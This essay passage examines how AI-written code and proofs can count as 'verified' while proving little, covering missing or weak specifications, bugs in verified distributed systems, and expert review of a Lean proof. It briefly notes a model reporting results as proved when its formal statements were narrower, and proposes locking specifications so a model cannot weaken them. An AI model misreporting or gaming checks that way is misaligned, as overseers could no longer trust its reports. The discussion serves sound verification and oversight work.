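Vempaty and colleagues showed that a program can count as "verified" without any general proof about its results. They repeated a method from 2025 in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 short tasks, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no "ensures" line. The instructions included an example that used test cases instead of a general requirement, and Dafny assumes during verification that such tests pass. Dafny had therefore proved that these programs would end and avoid certain errors, but nothing general about their results.

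Even so, 92.6 percent of all attempts passed the ordinary tests for these tasks. Only 77.4 percent passed a more thorough set, so more than a fifth of the programs Dafny had accepted failed at least one test. Vempaty and colleagues blamed the way people report such results, not the method, and the instructions probably explain much of the problem. Still, a manager who saw only the 99.1 percent figure would have been badly misled.

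They also tested their own system, in which one AI agent writes the specification, another writes the code, and every proof has to refer to the specification. That requirement rules out proofs with no "ensures" line, but not weak specifications. In one example, the specification for finding a maximum requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. The table shows what happened to the system's 6,870 attempts at the VeriContest problems.

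| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6,870 |
| Dafny accepted a proof for every part | 1,545 |
| The program also passed hidden tests | 1,316 |
| The specification also passed its own checks | 535 |

About 15 percent of the fully proved programs failed the hidden tests. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in translating the programs into Rust or in the tests could also be responsible.

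The last row is more worrying. To check a specification, the researchers turned its requirements into a small program and tested whether it accepted results known to be right and rejected results known to be wrong. They also checked whether the specification permitted the right inputs. Of the 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, 59 percent had a specification that failed these checks. The code in those programs may well have been correct, but the proofs didn't establish that it did what the task required.

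Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice such gaps in formal specifications. The closest evidence is Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers rejected only about half of the incorrect assertions. According to Xena, comparing a formal statement with the original is usually, but not always, easy for a mathematician who knows Lean. Besides reading the specification, reviewers can run it on a few wrong results, such as the empty list, and see whether it rejects them.

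Settling the specification before starting the proof also helps. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. The agents compare each formal statement with the paper before proving it, then take a digital fingerprint of the statement so that any later change can be detected. Without this procedure, the same model reported some results as proved even though their formal statements were narrower than those in the papers. A software team could likewise lock the specification before the model starts work, so that the model can't weaken it to make a difficult proof easier.

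Reviewers should read the formal specification, not just an English summary of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared two versions of an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written one. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem that Lean checked, but it means the check can't be used to judge the written argument. A model's English explanation of what it has proved may also differ from what was formally proved.

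### Faults in verified systems

Researchers verified large programs before models could help, and their experience shows where faults remain. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines and a machine-checked proof, but the researchers still found 16 bugs across the three.

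| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | deleting the old copy of the data before saving the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | accepting incorrect programs |
| Specifications and test conditions | 2 | allowing a server to carry out the same request twice |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers found many protocol bugs when they analyzed mature unverified systems, so the proofs had evidently worked. The bugs they did find in the verified systems were in the parts that were assumed to be correct without proof, typically only a few hundred lines of code.

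Some of these assumptions were about the outside world. One server was written to receive each request from the network in one piece, and crashed when only part of one arrived. Code that a tool had generated from a verified program crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof had not ruled this out because it did not cover how much memory the program needed. This resembles the TimSort failure, except that here the verified reasoning was correct for what it covered.

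The specification bug in IronFleet, one of the three systems, is the most instructive. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that doesn't recognize the repeat might charge a customer twice. IronFleet's code recognized repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the damaged program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't think the property they were proving included recognizing repeats. The two groups of experts therefore disagreed about what the specification ought to contain. Fonseca and colleagues admitted that they hadn't noticed the gap at first.

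They then automated the same trick in a tool that disables parts of a program, for example by removing a statement, and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification is missing something. This would suit AI-written software well, because a computer does nearly all the work and people need to check only the cases where a damaged program passes.

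The three bugs in the verification tools show that a checker can be wrong too. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can allow a proof of something false. Such bugs are a much smaller worry than a weak specification, because thousands of people rely on the same checker and someone is likely to find its faults. A specification may have only a handful of readers.

### Experts and a machine-checked proof

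In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reported 1,147 pages of material besides the Lean version. OpenAI gave the material to five outside experts, who withheld it from the public while they reviewed it.

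*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Douglas and colleagues therefore didn't need to check the steps. In early November, they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

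They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Like the incomplete sorting specification, the theorem could presumably have been true of something else. The experts wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. They also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which cannot be determined with a proof checker.

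This division of work between people and machines is encouraging, since the experts could spend all their time on what the theorem meant. But they were leading specialists examining one famous problem. Most software teams have nobody as able to notice that a specification is slightly too weak, and they would have to check the specification of every component.

Other recent proofs have had less scrutiny. Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers in October, and that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it.

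### What changes for a Cleanroom team

In Cleanroom, a wrong intended function anywhere in the program can mislead the reviewers. With a proof checker, only the top-level specification and the definitions it uses need human judgment. If a model writes a wrong invariant for an inner loop, the proof fails, and nobody has to read the invariants that pass.

Reading only the specification can save a lot of time. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of Lean, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. At the 30 lines an hour estimated from Goddard's records, reading everything would take about 8,300 hours, and reading the definitions about 190. Definitions this dense would take longer per line than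 Fortran did, but reading them would still take far less time than reading everything. According to Xena, though, no one is known to claim to have checked them carefully, so people may be unwilling to spend even 190 hours.

Leaving the proof to a machine saves people less work when the specification is much longer than the design, as it was for the COBOL Structuring Facility. Even if the machine did the whole proof, the team would still have most of the reading to do, because they would have to read the specification.

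Machine checking also answers some of the objections that De Millo and colleagues raised in 1979. Nobody has to read a dull proof if a computer checks it, and the model can write a new proof after a one-line change. Their objection about translating informal requirements into a formal specification still stands, and it matters more now that people have fewer other things to check.

A Cleanroom team that left the proof to a machine would also lose the pressure to simplify that Mills and colleagues valued, because a proof checker accepts a tangled program as readily as a simple one. The team could restore that pressure, perhaps by limiting the length of the proof. And the team would know its program less well when a customer asked for a change.

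Independent testers would still need to try the program on real networks and disks, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, and look for results that satisfy the specification but surprise the users. When they find a failure, it will usually be clear that the specification or a stated assumption is at fault. Mills and colleagues similarly wanted stable specifications so that everyone could tell whether the specifiers or the developers had made a mistake.

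For this to work, the team has to write its assumptions down. It could follow Wang's system, which lists each unproved input by name and reports a result as verified unconditionally only if there are none. For a program, the list might include "the network may deliver a message twice" and "no server falls more than 10,000 requests behind". Testers could then try to break each one.

### Work that is hard to specify formally

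Formal specifications suit sorting, encryption and file storage, where people can state exactly which results are acceptable. They suit other software, such as AOEXPERT/MVS, much less well. Its developers could have specified the format of its warnings exactly, but no formula defines which situations an experienced operator would want to hear about.

User interfaces have a similar difficulty. A team can require that every button respond within a tenth of a second, but not that a new employee find the right one. Teams usually learn whether people can find it by watching them use a working version, and what people do often changes the requirements.

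Frequent changes to the specification are a problem in themselves. A model could produce new code and proofs after each of the 150 to 200 updates typical at Goddard, but someone would have to check each time that the revised specification still described what the scientists wanted.

When a team translates an existing program, the old program can serve as the specification. For Bun, the Rust version would have to behave exactly like the Zig version. That requirement would have ruled out the placeholder of 64, but it would also preserve every bug in the original. To prove that the two versions match, the team would need exact formal descriptions of both languages and of everything the program does with files and networks.

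A team can often specify part of the behavior formally and judge the rest by other means. For Naur's text formatter, the team could require a proof that the output contains every word of the input in the same order and that no line is too long. This requirement would have caught the missing last word. Readers would still have to judge whether the page is pleasant to read.
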